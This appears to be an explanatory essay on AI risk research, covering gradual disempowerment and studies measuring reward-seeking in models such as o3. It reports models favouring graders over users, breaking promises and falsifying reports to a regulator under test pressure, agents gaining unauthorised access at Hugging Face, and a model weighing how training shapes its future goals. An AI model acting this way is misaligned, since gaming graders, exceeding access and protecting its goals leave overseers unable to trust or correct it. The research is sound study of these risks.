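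In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe how delegation could weaken people's position even if every AI system did as it was told. They argue that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. A government that got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies would have less reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated or content. Citizens would also have less power to object, since a strike achieves little when machines do the work.

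Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied on LessWrong that this seems unlikely if developers can cheaply make each AI system do what its user intends. People could then ask their own systems whether they were losing influence and what to do about it. This is a good reply to the worry that people wouldn't notice until it was too late, but it is less convincing where everyone can see the problem and nobody wants to act first. A company might know that automation was weakening its country's institutions and still automate because its competitors would.

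Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, dispute the link between AI systems' superiority and the loss of human control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. A program may predict share prices better than any trader, but it can't move money unless someone connects it to an account. On this view, people should concentrate on what they allow AI systems to do, and needn't prevent the systems from becoming more capable.

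The distinction is right, and it explains why people have not lost control of anything despite decades of superhuman chess programs. But capability affects how much power people are willing to give a system. A fund manager has much more reason to connect a trading program to an account if it trades well. Capable agents can also get access that nobody gave them, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face.

### What training can teach besides the task

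Unlike chess programs, language models may gain more than a skill from training, because they learn from text about the world, including text about how AI companies train and test their models. A model with this information can learn to reason about its *grader*, the automatic process that scores its answers, such as a set of tests or another AI model.

A model can earn a high reward by doing what its developers want or by doing whatever it thinks the grader will approve. The two behaviors look the same from outside as long as the grader approves of what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second behavior *reward-seeking* and try to measure it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a collaboration between OpenAI and the safety laboratory Apollo Research.

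One example comes from late in the training of OpenAI's o3, released in 2025. A user asked for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained stray text about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model answered 4.

Examples like this can't show how common the habit is, and asking the model about it doesn't work well. One model said it should follow users' wishes because that was what graders would reward. Højmark and colleagues instead changed what the model believed and watched whether its behaviour changed too:

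1. They chose a feature of computer code that makes no difference to how the program runs, such as single or double quotation marks.
2. They generated thousands of fake articles, memos and other documents in which the grader preferred double quotation marks and users preferred single ones. They trained one copy of the model on these documents.
3. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
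4. They gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and compared how often each used double quotation marks.

If the first copy used them 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The grader's and users' preferences must conflict because, in early trials with only one stated preference, models assumed that everyone else shared it. A model trying to please its users could therefore look as if it were trying to please the grader.

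To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of another model, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please.

They then applied it to several stages of o3's training. On average across 14 programming tests, the model sided with the grader more as training went on, while its preferences between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less.

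Quotation marks are harmless, so they also tested honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
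|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task roughly doubled the odds that the model would break a promise at the early stage, and multiplied them by about 68 at the late stage. The companion post *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) reports that the gap was also larger at the late stage in a second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator.

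The late model broke its promise about 87% of the time before it had seen any fake documents. Its behaviour hardly changed after it read documents saying that the grader rewarded finished work, but it changed a lot after documents saying that the grader rewarded honesty. Perhaps so much training on programming tasks had already led it to expect graders to reward finished work. But the documents also mentioned honesty often, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that this made the model more honest in both conditions.

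These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the results don't show how often the released model would break a promise. The method measures reward-seeking only in the kinds of task tested, which were mostly programming. It also can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal.

The trend's most important limitation is that it comes from one training run. In December, the LessWrong user vigji tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026). This was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it counts against the idea that reinforcement learning always makes models seek reward.

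Models that have learned to cheat on tests seem to show a larger gap in the grader's favour. In one such version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the gap averaged 86 points, compared with 33 for the normal version. The gap changed much less in a cheating version of Kimi K2.5. Redwood Research, which trained both cheating versions, also thought that Kimi had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

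Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. Working out what the grader rewards can help with nearly every programming task, while a trick for one task may be useless on the next.

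A simpler model in the LessWrong post *Physics of RL* shows how this could happen. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in a share p of its attempts. Its average reward is s in those attempts and l in the others, where l reflects skills that are useful only in that environment. The overall average is

ps + (1 − p)l

Training changes both the habit and the local skill in whatever direction raises this average. If both are equally easy to learn, the push towards the habit is proportional to p(1 − p)(s − l), and the push towards the local skill to (1 − p)l(1 − l). If the model thinks about the grader in 1% of attempts (p = 0.01), and earns 0.7 when it does (s) and 0.4 when it doesn't (l), the two pushes are about 0.003 and 0.24. The local skill then improves 80 times as fast, so the advantage of thinking about the grader disappears before the habit can spread.

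If the same amount of training is divided among 80 environments, each local skill gets one eightieth of the practice, but the habit is practiced in all of them, so training at first pushes equally toward the habit and each local skill. With many more environments, the habit can become dominant before the local skills catch up. The rarer the habit is at first, the more varied the training has to be for this to happen. This is worrying if developers really are using a million environments, although many of those are probably similar enough to share local skills.

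The calculation holds only if thinking about the grader earns more reward to begin with, and if that habit carries over between environments while local skills don't. These assumptions may be false. Varied training should also favour good habits that carry over, such as checking arithmetic, which will help a model in many environments. The calculation therefore explains how reward-seeking could spread, but only measurements of real training runs can show whether it does.

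Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several motives that training could favour, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Developers can make them less likely with *inoculation prompting*, which means telling a model during training that exploiting a loophole is acceptable in that exercise. The model can then get the reward without learning to go against its instructions. Højmark and colleagues regard this as only a partial remedy.

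### From a good grade to a lasting aim

Unlike Stockfish, a model that seeks reward has an interest in the people and software that judge its work. But an interest in one grade is very different from a plan to escape human control, since the model may have no reason to care what happens after it gets that grade.

AI systems can do damage even when their aims are short-lived. For the agents that broke into Hugging Face, the aim of passing their tests was enough, and training could plausibly have encouraged that aim.

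A lasting aim would be more dangerous, because a model could behave well throughout training to keep the aim from changing. To do that, it would have to think about how its present actions affect its future training. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, occasionally did so without prompting. It reasoned that a bad action now might make similar actions more likely later, and considered this when deciding what to do.

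In the examples Højmark and Newman found, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. They came across this reasoning while reading records from standard tests, so their examples don't establish how often it occurs or how much it changes the model's behaviour. The same reasoning could protect a bad goal just as well, and a model doing that during training might look exactly like a well-behaved one from the outside.
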